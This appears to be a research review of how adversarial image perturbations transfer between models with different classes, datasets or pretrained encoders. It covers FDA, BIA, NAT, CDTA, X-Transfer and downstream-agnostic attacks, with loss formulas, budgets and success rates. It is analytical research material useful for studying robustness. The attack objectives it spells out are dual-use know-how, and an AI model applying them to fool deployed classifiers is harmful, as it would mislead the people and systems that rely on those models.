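The stripes cannot make a victim model give a chosen answer. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to do this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, using surrogates and victims that shared no classes. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "snake" and "boat", then trained the surrogates on 15 and the victims on the other 15. In Test 1, many of the victims' classes were similar to the surrogates' classes, such as big cats and house cats. Test 2 was harder, with all the dogs assigned to the surrogates and all the cats to the victims.

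The attacker first submits ordinary pictures from the surrogate's classes to the victim and records the answers in a table:

$$C_{ij} = \text{share of pictures from surrogate class } j \text{ that the victim labels } i$$

If the victim labels most lizards "snake", lizards are a promising proxy for snakes. To find such correspondences, the attacker queries the victim with unperturbed images and needs only the predicted labels. The correspondences were similar for victims with different architectures, which suggests that they depend mainly on the data. Many were intuitive enough for an attacker to guess.

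The next step is to perturb an image toward the proxy class. The baseline attack, TMIM, simply raises the surrogate's output for that class. The alternative, FDA, uses a set $\mathcal{L}$ of the surrogate's intermediate layers. For each layer $\ell$, the attacker trains a small classifier to estimate the probability that the features $f_\ell(x)$ come from the proxy class. The attack then maximizes

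$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\left[p\big(y_{\text{proxy}}\mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\big)+\eta\,\frac{\|f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x)\|_2}\right]$$

The first term makes the image's features resemble those of the proxy class. The second, whose weight $\eta$ is at most 0.00001, moves them away from the original features.

Both attacks used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 as joint surrogates and ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table lists the rate of any error first and the rate of the intended error second, both as percentages averaged over six victim models.

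| Test | Target class | Proxy class | TMIM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any dog | spaniel | 27.6 / 13.8 | 75.4 / 69.2 |
| 1 | large vehicle | small vehicle | 26.3 / 6.2 | 75.8 / 65.3 |
| 1 | snake | lizard | 31.6 / 12.3 | 69.8 / 56.5 |
| 1 | large vehicle | boat | 25.2 / 1.1 | 59.9 / 2.1 |
| 2 | large vehicle | train | 29.5 / 8.1 | 60.8 / 44.8 |
| 2 | house cat | spaniel | 26.0 / 5.1 | 59.7 / 22.5 |
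| 2 | fungus | fruit | 25.5 / 2.2 | 51.7 / 5.6 |

FDA often made the victim choose a class that the surrogate had never learned. Inkawhich and colleagues trained the models with a standard script that starts from random weights by default, so shared pretraining probably doesn't explain this. Perturbing the features seems to work better than relying on the surrogate's final decision boundaries, which separate classes that the victim does not have, because the layers respond to scales, wheels or fur, which may appear in both sets of classes.

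A strong correspondence between classes was not enough for a targeted attack to transfer. The victim models tended to label boats as large vehicles, but they gave that label to only 2.1% of images perturbed toward "boat". They misclassified 59.9% of the images, so if the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, about 4.3% of the images would have been labeled large vehicles by chance. Perhaps the models label boats this way because of their overall shape, which a faint perturbation cannot add.

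Success also depended on the starting image. With lizards as the proxy for snakes, FDA succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures.

An attacker who can keep querying the victim can use a transferred perturbation as a starting point. With monkeys as the proxy for mustelids (weasels and their relatives), FDA's targeted success rate rose from 24% without further queries to 81% after 1,000. An attack that used only queries reached 30%. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) also combines transfer with queries. It reports worse results when the surrogate and victim share neither data nor categories than when they share a dataset, and attributes the decline to weaker transfer between the models.

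### The same mistake or a different one

If the classes differ, the victim may lack the class that the surrogate wrongly predicts. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a victim repeats the surrogate's wrong answer and how often it gives a different wrong answer. It counted only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and on which the attack fooled the surrogate. The models always shared a dataset and its classes, so the results bear on class mismatch only indirectly.

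When an attack transferred on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or STL-10 (another ten-class photograph collection), both models usually predicted the same wrong class. Larger perturbations made this happen more often but did not reduce the share of cases in which the models predicted different wrong classes. Even when the two models had the same architecture and starting weights, about 20% of one-step targeted attacks on STL-10 led them to predict different wrong classes.

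Waseda and colleagues explain this with the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. A perturbation may contain patterns for both "deer" and "truck", and models that weight them differently will predict different classes. To test this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 images to make a ResNet-18 predict one random class and a VGG-16 predict another. Both attacks succeeded on 95.4% of images. They then trained new networks on these images, labeled with either the ResNet-18's target classes or the VGG-16's.

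Most of the new networks scored well above chance (10%) on clean test images, so the perturbations contained useful patterns for both classes. However, with the labels meant for the VGG-16, a new VGG-16 scored 71.0% but a new ResNet-18 scored only 10.2%. Some patterns that one architecture learns easily may be almost useless to another, though the ResNet-18's training run may also have failed.

Using more than one surrogate favors patterns that many models recognize. Waseda and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 alone and tested the images that fooled it on a VGG-16. The VGG-16 assigned 9% of them to the same wrong class as the ResNet-18 and 5% to a different wrong class. When they added a DenseNet-121 as a second surrogate, these figures rose to 28% and 7%.

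They also tested 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700, to see what happens when classes are very similar. If the victim's errors were random, about 1% of them would match the surrogate's. Untargeted attacks often caused both models to make the same mistake, and when the victim chose a different wrong variant, it tended to be from the same manufacturer as the surrogate's choice. With randomly chosen targets, only 6% to 10% of a VGG-16's errors matched those of a ResNet-18 surrogate, and when the errors differed, the victim chose a variant from another manufacturer more often than under untargeted attacks.

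An untargeted perturbation therefore seems to push an image toward a group of similar classes. If the victim had not been trained on the wrong class that the surrogate predicts, it would probably predict a related wrong class, and the attack would still succeed. Waseda and colleagues did not test this by removing classes.

### Why untargeted attacks tolerate a mismatch better

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) already reported that untargeted attacks transfer much better than targeted ones on large datasets such as ImageNet. A mismatch in classes adds to this advantage. Let $z_k$ be the victim's score for class $k$. The two kinds of attack succeed under these conditions:

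$$\text{untargeted: } z_k > z_y \text{ for some } k \ne y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } z_t > z_k \text{ for all } k \ne t$$

With 365 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 364 other classes scores higher than the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than all 364 others. Disrupting the textures that support the correct class lowers its score $z_y$, which makes it easier for many other classes to outscore it, whatever those classes are. A targeted attack also has to raise the target's score, using whatever features the proxy class shares with the target.

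Inkawhich and colleagues' results make it possible to compare the two. They also attacked classifiers trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes, using ImageNet surrogates. Eight of the 20 targets were also ImageNet classes, such as "carousel". The other 12 had only a related proxy, such as "mountain tent" for "campsite". These are FDA's average rates over all the published class pairs, in percent:

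| Victim's data | Relation between target and proxy | Any error | Intended error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, Test 1 | mostly close | 63.5 | 32.5 |
| ImageNet groups, Test 2 | more distant | 54.5 | 21.1 |
| Places365 | same class | 88.8 | 43.7 |
| Places365 | related class | 83.7 | 26.4 |

On Places365, the rate of intended errors was about 40% lower without a matching class, while the overall error rate was only about 6% lower. The drop from Test 1 to Test 2 was also proportionally larger for intended errors. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose the pairs and some targets may be harder to achieve.

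Simply damaging an image also helps untargeted attacks more than targeted ones, since damage can cause an error but will seldom produce a chosen class. On Places365, even TMIM caused errors on 53% to 64% of images, depending on the class pair, but it never produced the target class on much more than 10%. A high untargeted success rate between models with different classes may therefore reflect the victim's fragility more than any features it shares with the surrogate. FDA's success in getting 65.3% of images classified as large vehicles is harder to explain without shared features.

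## Perturbations learned on one image domain and used on another

If stripes that carry no information about a victim's classes can still fool it, an attacker may not need images that resemble the victim's training images either. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reports that perturbations learned on paintings, comics or medical images can fool ImageNet classifiers, with success rates of up to about 99%.

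### A generator trained on paintings

The attack trains a generator to perturb images. During training, the generator perturbs a painting, and clipping keeps the result within the perturbation budget. A surrogate classifier then scores both the clean and the perturbed painting. The generator's weights are updated to increase the surrogate's loss, while the surrogate's weights stay fixed. The trained generator can perturb a new photograph in a single pass.

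Paintings have no ImageNet labels, so the loss uses the class $y$ that the surrogate predicts for the clean painting. An ordinary classification loss depends only on the scores of the perturbed image. Naseer and colleagues' relativistic loss depends on how much the scores have changed. If the surrogate gives class $k$ a score of $a_k$ before the perturbation and $a'_k$ after it, the generator maximizes

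$$L_{\text{rel}} = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

This loss rises when the score for $y$ falls relative to the scores for the other classes.

The relativistic loss mainly helps by giving a stronger gradient when the surrogate is confident. Suppose the clean scores are 5 for $y$ and 1 for the only other class, and the perturbation has no effect yet. The surrogate gives $y$ a probability of 0.982, so the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score of $y$ has size $1 - 0.982 = 0.018$. The relativistic loss uses the differences between the perturbed and clean scores, which are both 0, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.5 and the gradient has size 0.5, nearly 28 times as large.

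The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other ImageNet classifiers by about 7 to 9 percentage points when the training images were paintings and the surrogate was a ResNet-152. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Naseer and colleagues suggest that the generator learns a signal that does not depend on the image domain. But all the classifiers in this test were trained on ImageNet, so stronger gradients alone may explain the result. In a supplementary test, Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained classifiers on each from scratch. The relativistic loss also improved transfer to the unseen classes.

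### Which dataset the 99% depends on

The attack involves three datasets: the generator's training images, the surrogate's training data, and the victim's training data. In the experiments behind the 99% figure, only the generator's images came from outside ImageNet. The generator was trained on paintings, using gradients from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. At a budget of 10/255, its perturbations fooled that VGG-16 on 99.6% of photographs, the closely related VGG-19 on 99.0%, and ResNet-152 on 47.9%.

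A harder test replaced the surrogate with ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. These are the fooling rates on ImageNet photographs at the same budget, in percent:

| Surrogate | Generator's images | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | paintings | 85.9 | 75.2 |
| ChexNet, trained on X-rays | comics | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| ChexNet, trained on X-rays | paintings | 47.1 | 29.0 |
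| ChexNet, trained on X-rays | chest X-rays | 40.8 | 20.5 |
| None (Gaussian noise) | | 23.6 | 17.1 |

The surrogate's training data matter far more than the generator's images. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, training the generator on ImageNet instead of paintings raised the fooling rate on VGG-19 from 85.9% to 93.3%. Keeping the paintings but replacing ResNet-152 with ChexNet lowered the rate from 85.9% to 47.1%. This replacement also changed the surrogate's architecture, but the fooling rate dropped on DenseNet-121 too, which architecture cannot easily explain because ChexNet has the same architecture as that victim.

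When both the generator's images and the surrogate's training data were X-rays, the attack beat noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by less than 4 on DenseNet-121. Even these margins may overstate the attack's advantage, because Gaussian noise that stays within the budget may change most pixels by less than the limit, while a generator can learn to change many of them by the full limit. The X-ray attack reached 88.1% on VGG-19 at a budget of 32/255, but noise alone reached 61.1%.

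The ChexNet model tested may also have started from ImageNet weights, as the original CheXNet did and medical image classifiers often do. The experiment is therefore some evidence that attacks can transfer between very different domains, but much weaker evidence than the 99% figure suggests.

### Attacking middle layers instead of class scores

A loss based on class scores ties the perturbation to the surrogate's own classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* that this leads to overfitting when the victim performs a different task. They assume the attacker has only ImageNet photographs and classifiers, while the victim is built for another task, such as identifying car models.

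Their attack, BIA, trains a generator to change the features at a middle layer $L$ of the surrogate. If $\phi_L(x)$ is that layer's output for a clean image and $x'$ is the perturbed image, the generator minimizes

$$\cos\big(\phi_L(x'),\ \phi_L(x)\big)$$

No class label or score appears in this objective, and the victim still receives only an image.

With a ResNet-152 surrogate, attacking an early layer worked best against classifiers for small, general images, such as those in CIFAR-10. A middle layer worked best against classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft, and a late layer against other ImageNet classifiers. This pattern is consistent with features becoming more specific to ImageNet in later layers.

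Zhang and colleagues also propose two additions to BIA. Random normalization varies the brightness and contrast of the training images, to imitate datasets with different pixel statistics. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are random draws, it replaces each image with

$$\sigma\,\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}+\mu$$

The other addition averages the layer's channels into a map of where the features respond most, then gives those positions more weight in the loss. This reduces the influence of channels that respond to the wrong part of an unfamiliar image. Random normalization helped more on the small, general images, and the weighting helped more on birds, cars and aircraft.

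### Birds, cars and aircraft

Several later attacks use the same benchmark as BIA. The benchmark has three fine-grained datasets, which require a classifier to distinguish 200 bird species, 196 car models or 100 aircraft variants. The victim models for each dataset are a ResNet-50, an SENet154 and an SE-ResNet101.

In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) found that LTP, an earlier middle-layer attack, mostly disturbed a few channels that respond to similar circular textures. In one example, about 83% of the 512 channels in the attacked VGG-16 layer hardly changed. The attack should therefore have little effect on a victim model that does not rely on such textures.

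NAT therefore trains a separate generator for each channel $j$, to maximize

$$\big\|\phi_L^j(x)-\phi_L^j(x')\big\|_2^2$$

Nakka and Alahi first trained all 512 generators on about 3% of ImageNet's training images. They kept the 40 that best fooled a separate DenseNet-121 and trained those on the full set. These are the nine victims' average accuracies at a budget of 10/255:

| Attack | What its loss uses | Accuracy under attack (%) |
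|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.8 |
| Naseer and colleagues | class scores | 70.7 |
| BIA | a whole middle layer | 50.9 |
| LTP | a whole middle layer | 50.1 |
| NAT, one query | one channel | 40.9 |
| NAT, ten queries | one channel per query | 18.0 |
| NAT, forty queries | one channel per query | 12.4 |

With one query, the attacker submits one perturbed version of each image, as in the other attacks. With ten queries, the attacker submits versions from ten generators and succeeds if any of them fools the victim, which requires seeing the victim's answers. Even random patterns would succeed more often with ten attempts, so only the one-query result is directly comparable with the earlier methods.

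NAT's advantage also depends on the victim. On the three ResNet-50 victims, LTP lowered average accuracy to 24.1%, compared with 30.2% for NAT with one query, so NAT's lead comes from the other two architectures. The choice of surrogate matters at least as much as the method. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate lowered average accuracy under plain BIA from 51.1% to 29.2%, which is below NAT's one-query result with VGG-16.

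Neither paper's benchmark table includes random noise, but ordinary PGD serves as a rough control. The victim models still averaged 84.3% accuracy under PGD perturbations made on VGG-16 with the same budget. BIA and NAT lowered accuracy much more, so general damage to the images probably explains little of their effect.

### How different the training data really were

The bird, car and aircraft victim models almost certainly started from ImageNet weights. Zhang and colleagues do not name the starting weights, but these models scale their input with ImageNet's pixel statistics, while the CIFAR-10 victims do not. They were also trained with DCL, a method that usually starts from a pretrained network. The bird models reach about 87% accuracy after training on roughly 30 photographs per species, which would be very hard from random weights.

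A VGG-16 surrogate and a ResNet-50 victim have different architectures and so share no weights, but both were first trained on ImageNet. The experiment is therefore closer to an attack between two ImageNet models, one of which has since been fine-tuned.

BIA from VGG-16 reduced an ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.6% to 25.4%, a relative drop of 66%. The relative drops were 63% for the bird ResNet-50, 58% for the car model and 69% for the aircraft model. Fine-tuning on a narrower dataset seems to have offered little protection.

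Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator on bird photographs, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. Its perturbations reduced accuracy on aircraft from about 92% to 57.9%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 93.8% to 82.6%. The bird and aircraft classifiers' shared ImageNet training might explain the difference, although the aircraft images, at 448 by 448 pixels, are also much closer in size to the bird images than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images are. Similarity of subject does not explain it, because CIFAR-10 contains both birds and airplanes.

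Adding ImageNet surrogates produced a similar contrast. Training the BIA generator against four surrogates instead of VGG-16 alone lowered the bird SENet154's accuracy under attack from 53.0% to 29.2%, but lowered the CIFAR-10 victim's only from 57.4% to 55.0%.

BIA's effect varied among victim models with no apparent prior training on ImageNet. BIA from VGG-16 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 22.5%. PGD alone reduced it to 48.0%, so part of the drop is probably due to the victim's own fragility. BIA reduced accuracy only from 96.0% to 90.4% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and from 77.6% to 69.5% on STL-10. STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet, so even closely related images did not guarantee strong transfer.

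The fine-grained results are good evidence that an attacker can fool a specialized classifier without access to its training images or labels, but weak evidence about models whose training data has nothing in common. Companies often fine-tune public models, so the benchmark may still be a realistic test of the threat.

### Victims trained from scratch

In *CDTA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained all 16 victim models from random weights, so the victims shared no pretraining with the attacker's models. They trained four architectures on each of four datasets (comic books, flowers, birds and food), while the attacker had access only to ImageNet.

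Their surrogate is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels. It learns to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar features, a method called contrastive learning. Li and colleagues left out alterations that strongly change color and removed fine detail from the training images, to balance the surrogate's reliance on shape and texture. The attack then maximizes

$$\sum_{l}\frac{\|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2}-\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big)$$

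where $h_l$ is the output of one of three intermediate layers and $h$ is the surrogate's final output. CDTA optimizes each image separately in 30 steps.

The table shows the average success rate over the four victims for each dataset, in percent. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum, and the BIA row uses the version with random normalization. The bottom two rows are averages of the published results for CDTA's attack on other surrogates.

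| Attack | Comics | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 35.2 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 44.7 |
| Naseer and colleagues | 74.4 | 21.3 | 57.4 | 88.5 |
| BIA | 61.8 | 17.8 | 42.5 | 82.7 |
| CDTA | 83.8 | 27.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 |
| CDTA, ordinary ImageNet classifier as surrogate | 66.6 | 11.3 | 64.8 | 79.5 |
| CDTA, standard contrastive surrogate | 26.1 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 40.9 |

These results show that an attack can transfer without shared pretrained weights, sometimes very well. But the perturbation budget was 16/255, compared with 10/255 in the fine-grained benchmark, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show how much shared ImageNet pretraining helps the attacker. Measuring that would require training the same victim models with and without the shared weights and attacking them with the same perturbations.

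Li and colleagues report neither the victims' clean accuracy nor a random-noise control. The bottom row gives a rough idea of how much ordinary errors or fragile victims might explain, because it uses the same budget and loss with a much less effective surrogate. That surrogate still reached 40.9% on food, so these factors may account for a good part of CDTA's 94.2%. The gap between 17.8% and 81.6% on birds is much harder to explain this way.

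All three surrogates in the CDTA rows have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs, but the training method made a difference of up to 64 percentage points. A researcher who tested only one surrogate could easily attribute a failed transfer to the dataset when the training method caused it.

Similarity to ImageNet does not obviously explain why some victim models were easier to attack than others. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and few flower classes, which might explain why the bird models were easier to attack than the flower models. But it has only one class for comic books, and CDTA succeeded on 83.8% of comics. The flower models may have learned features that are harder to disrupt.

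The ranking of the older methods also reversed. BIA clearly beat Naseer and colleagues' attack on the fine-grained benchmark but lost to it on all four datasets here. This may be because BIA targets the middle layers, where fine-tuned victims keep much of their ImageNet training, while victims trained from scratch have to learn their own features. BIA's original experiments offer some support. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, BIA lowered the fine-grained victims' accuracy by 33 points more than the older attack did, but it was slightly less effective on the four datasets of smaller images.

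Other differences could also have reversed the ranking, including the larger budget and the blurring that Li and colleagues applied to the generated images. In a review, Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks fail to beat established baselines under common settings, and they suspect that some earlier comparisons were unfair.

### Encoders trained on different web collections

Most of the evidence so far involves ImageNet as the source dataset, the target dataset, or both. Image-text encoders allow a test at a much larger scale, because several organizations have trained them separately on their own collections of web images. CLIP, the best-known family, has an image encoder and a text encoder that are trained to produce similar vectors for a matching image and caption. It classifies a photograph by comparing the image's vector with those for the class names, so it needs no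 training on the classes themselves.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) computed universal perturbations and tested them on nine CLIP-style encoders. OpenAI trained five of these on its WebImageText collection. The other four were SigLIP (trained on WebLI), EVA02 (LAION-2B), CLIPA (DataComp) and the largest MetaCLIP encoder (MetaCLIP's own data).

The attack looks for one pattern $\delta$ that makes an encoder's vector for a perturbed image as unlike its vector for the clean image as possible, on average over ImageNet photographs. It draws on a pool of up to 64 surrogate encoders but uses only some of them at each step. It selects those with the highest values of

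$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is high for encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled. Here $n_i$ counts the selections of encoder $i$ and $n$ counts all selections, so the second term is larger for encoders that the attack has rarely used. With a pool of 16 encoders, this rule had an average success rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for random selection, so most of the benefit comes from having many surrogates.

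Success is the share of the victim's clean accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table gives the average success across the nine victims at a budget of 12/255. Meta-UAP is an earlier universal perturbation computed on ordinary image classifiers. Huang and colleagues took it from its official repository.

| Surrogates | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Average of eight datasets |
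|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several image classifiers (Meta-UAP) | 30.9 | 79.3 | 25.9 | 50.8 |
| 1 CLIP-style encoder | 31.2 | 72.7 | 19.2 | 48.4 |
| Pool of 16 | 56.0 | 86.6 | 46.8 | 69.2 |
| Pool of 64 | 63.4 | 87.6 | 57.1 | 75.6 |

A single pattern therefore substantially harmed encoders outside the pool. Meta-UAP, whose surrogates were ordinary classifiers, did about as well as a pattern from one CLIP-style encoder. This suggests that a surrogate's resemblance to the victim matters less for universal perturbations than expected, at least when the attacker can combine several surrogates. However, some of the harm on small CIFAR-10 images may be damage that any noise of similar strength would cause, and the table has no random-noise row to check this.

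The attack did not use the victims' weights, but the surrogates it selected most often included encoders trained on MetaCLIP and DataComp data, the same collections used to train two of the victims. The public collections also overlap because LAION, DataComp and MetaCLIP all draw on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The encoders were therefore trained separately, but not on fully independent datasets. Five of the nine victims were trained on the same OpenAI collection, so the average across victims gives that collection extra weight.

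Huang and colleagues report that changing the images used to compute the pattern had little effect on how well it transferred. This agrees with the experiments on paintings, where the surrogate's training mattered much more than the generator's images. The surrogate's training data did affect how the patterns looked, since encoders trained on aerial and satellite images produced patterns that resembled such images.

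Architecture also had a large effect. Patterns from convolutional encoders transferred poorly to vision transformers, while patterns from transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. Comparing victims trained on different datasets can therefore be misleading when their architectures also differ. The OpenAI ViT-L/14 and the MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 are easier to compare because they share an architecture. *XSPA* (2026), which perturbs only pixels along an X shape, reports success rates on 300 photographs of 59.3% for the OpenAI model and 39.3% for the MetaCLIP model. Training data may explain part of this difference, but the difference could reflect how fragile each encoder is as much as how well perturbations transfer between them.

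The gap in success rate between the surrogate and other encoders is wider when an attack uses a single surrogate. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) used infrared images of people to optimize a visible patch on one encoder at a time, then tested it on encoders from OpenAI, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP. Patches made on OpenAI's encoder fooled it on 94% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset, but averaged only 31% to 51% across the victim encoders. If that average includes OpenAI's own encoder, the rate on the others was even lower. Patches made on MetaCLIP averaged 13% to 28%.

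Transfer weakens further when the task also changes. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) computed universal perturbations on CLIP and on ALBEF, another image-text model, using the Flickr30K collection. It then applied them to BLIP, a captioning model, on MSCOCO images, and every attack it compared became much weaker. The data, architecture and training objective all changed together, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from the data.

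## Downstream models that share one pretrained encoder

A perturbation computed on one image encoder often loses much of its effect on a separately trained one. An attacker avoids this problem if the victim model's developers used a public encoder, because the attacker can download the same one. The attacker then has most of the victim model's weights without knowing its task, labels or training images.

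If the victim is a linear probe on frozen features, a perturbation $\delta$ changes its scores by

$$W\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big)$$

Only $W$ depends on the victim's task, so the attacker can compute the part in parentheses without any task data. The perturbation shifts the features by the same amount in every model that uses the frozen encoder.

Whether that shift causes an error depends on the head, the final layer that each developer trains. Suppose a perturbation changes an image's features from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$. A head with $W = (1, 0)$ uses only the first feature and predicts "cat" if the score is positive. Its score falls from 1 to $-1$, so its prediction changes. Another head, which recognizes outdoor scenes with $W = (0, 1)$, uses only the second feature, so its score stays at 1 and its prediction doesn't change.

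Sharing an encoder is therefore not sufficient for an attack to transfer. With several classes, the correct class $y$ has some lead over each other class $k$, and the perturbation changes that lead by

$$(w_y - w_k)\cdot\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big)$$

where $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the rows of $W$ for the two classes. An attacker who doesn't know these rows can improve the odds by making the shift large and spreading it over many features. A head with more classes also has more leads that the shift might overturn.

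### Pushing the features away from their original values

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, computed universal perturbations on public encoders and tested them on models that had been through full fine-tuning on ten other datasets. Their attack maximizes the size of the first layer's output $f_1$, averaged over ImageNet photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|f_1(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

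The best version also includes images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, so that the perturbation depends less on ImageNet's pixel statistics. Ban and Dong chose the first layer because fine-tuning changed the early layers least. Attacking the middle layers worked better on ImageNet itself, but not after fine-tuning.

With a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the attack's average success rate was 77.8% on a ResNet-50, 72.2% on a ResNet-101 and 95.3% on a vision transformer. Both ResNets were pretrained with contrastive learning, and the transformer with MAE, which trains a model to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

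These rates include errors the models make on unperturbed inputs. As a rough control, the least effective older attack in the same comparison averaged 43.9%, 40.3% and 22.6% on the three encoders. The transformer result is therefore mostly due to the attack, but ordinary errors and general fragility may account for much of the ResNet results. Ban and Dong also saved each perturbation at four points during its optimization and reported the best result, a choice that an attacker with no access to the victim model could not make.

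*AdvEncoder* is the attack in Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*. It uses the encoder's final features and does not need the pretraining data. A generator produces one universal perturbation by minimizing a loss with three parts. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between the features of perturbed image $i$ and clean image $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant, the main part is

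$$\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Minimizing one part of the loss makes each perturbed image less similar to its clean version than to other images. Another part rewards changes to fine detail, and the last penalizes the overall size of the perturbation.

Zhou and colleagues tested ResNet-18 encoders from 14 training methods, with a budget of 10/255. On six ImageNet encoders with STL-10 as the downstream dataset, AdvEncoder averaged 56.3% and Ban and Dong's best version averaged 40.0%. Both attacks computed the perturbation from CIFAR-10 images, which put Ban and Dong's method at a disadvantage because they designed it to use the pretraining data. An older generator-based attack averaged only 15.3%, which suggests that general damage to the images explains little of AdvEncoder's success. A visible patch covering 3% of the image was more effective, averaging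 91% to 95% for ImageNet encoders, depending on the training method.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, perturb each image separately. A vision transformer represents an image as a sequence of feature vectors called tokens, most of which correspond to small squares of the picture. Their attack, DTA, minimizes the average cosine between the clean and perturbed tokens at layer $k$:

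$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f_k(x)_t,\ f_k(x+\delta)_t\big)$$

DTA attacks the first layer and stops if the average cosine falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it attacks all the layers in the upper two thirds of the network at once, picks the four whose tokens changed most, and starts again on those four.

The layers most vulnerable to attack depended on how the encoder was pretrained. In the 12-layer ViT-Base, the early layers were most vulnerable for MAE, the middle layers for DINO (another method that uses no labels) and the last layers for AugReg, which uses ImageNet labels. This helps explain why Ban and Dong's first-layer attack can fail even when the attacker has the right encoder. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on fully fine-tuned models, it succeeded on 94.7% of images for MAE, 34.4% for AugReg and 23.0% for DINO. DTA succeeded on 94.8%, 96.4% and 88.1%, respectively.

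Attacks on a shared encoder can also harm models for tasks other than classification. DTA lowered the average precision of an object detector built on the MAE encoder from 51.5 to 35.6, and a segmentation model's overlap score from 48.1 to 15.5. Ban and Dong's universal perturbation lowered the same scores to 35.7 and 17.5. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) uses a public video encoder to attack both fine-tuned video models and ones with frozen features.

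### Making every downstream model give the same answer

A targeted attack seems to require the victim's class names, which the attacker doesn't have. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, use a picture as the target instead. A generator perturbs each image $x$ so that its features match those of a chosen image $x_t$, by minimizing

$$2\,\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_t)\big\|_2+\|\delta\|_2$$

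If the features match exactly, every head on the frozen encoder gives the perturbed image the same label as $x_t$, whatever the head's weights, so the uncertainty in the two-feature example disappears. A head can still be correct, but only if the label it gives $x_t$ is also the right label for $x$.

The tests used ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with ten methods. The success rate is the share of perturbed images that receive the label of the target image $x_t$. In many cases it was 100%, and accuracy fell to about 10% because the model assigned the same label to every image. For nine other target images, tested on one encoder, average success rates ranged from 84% to 100%.

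The attack depended on perturbing each image separately. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with a universal perturbation, the same for every image, average success fell from 99.98% to 34.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.97% to 9.1% on Animals-10, a ten-class set of animal photographs. A universal perturbation can cause errors by disturbing features in many ways, but using one to move every image's features to the same point is much harder.

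Lei and colleagues clip the perturbations to a budget but do not give its value. Without the penalty on $\|\delta\|_2$, the perturbed images were visibly different from the originals, so the budget may be large. Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those at 10/255.

### From frozen features to full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning replaces the public encoder $\phi$ with a changed encoder $\phi'$, and the scores then change by

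$$W\big(\phi'(x+\delta)-\phi'(x)\big)$$

The attacker can no longer compute the feature shift exactly, and the attack works only to the extent that $\phi'$ responds to the perturbation as $\phi$ did. Parameter-efficient methods freeze the pretrained weights and train small additions. LoRA adds a compact correction to the weights of the attention layers, and AdaptFormer adds small modules alongside the fully connected layers.

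Zheng and colleagues compared the three kinds of fine-tuning on the same ten downstream datasets that Ban and Dong used. The table gives success rates in percent at a perturbation budget of 10/255, averaged over the datasets and the three ViT-Base encoders. NRDM is an older attack that perturbs each image to distort the features of one layer.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
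| Ban and Dong | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| NRDM | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
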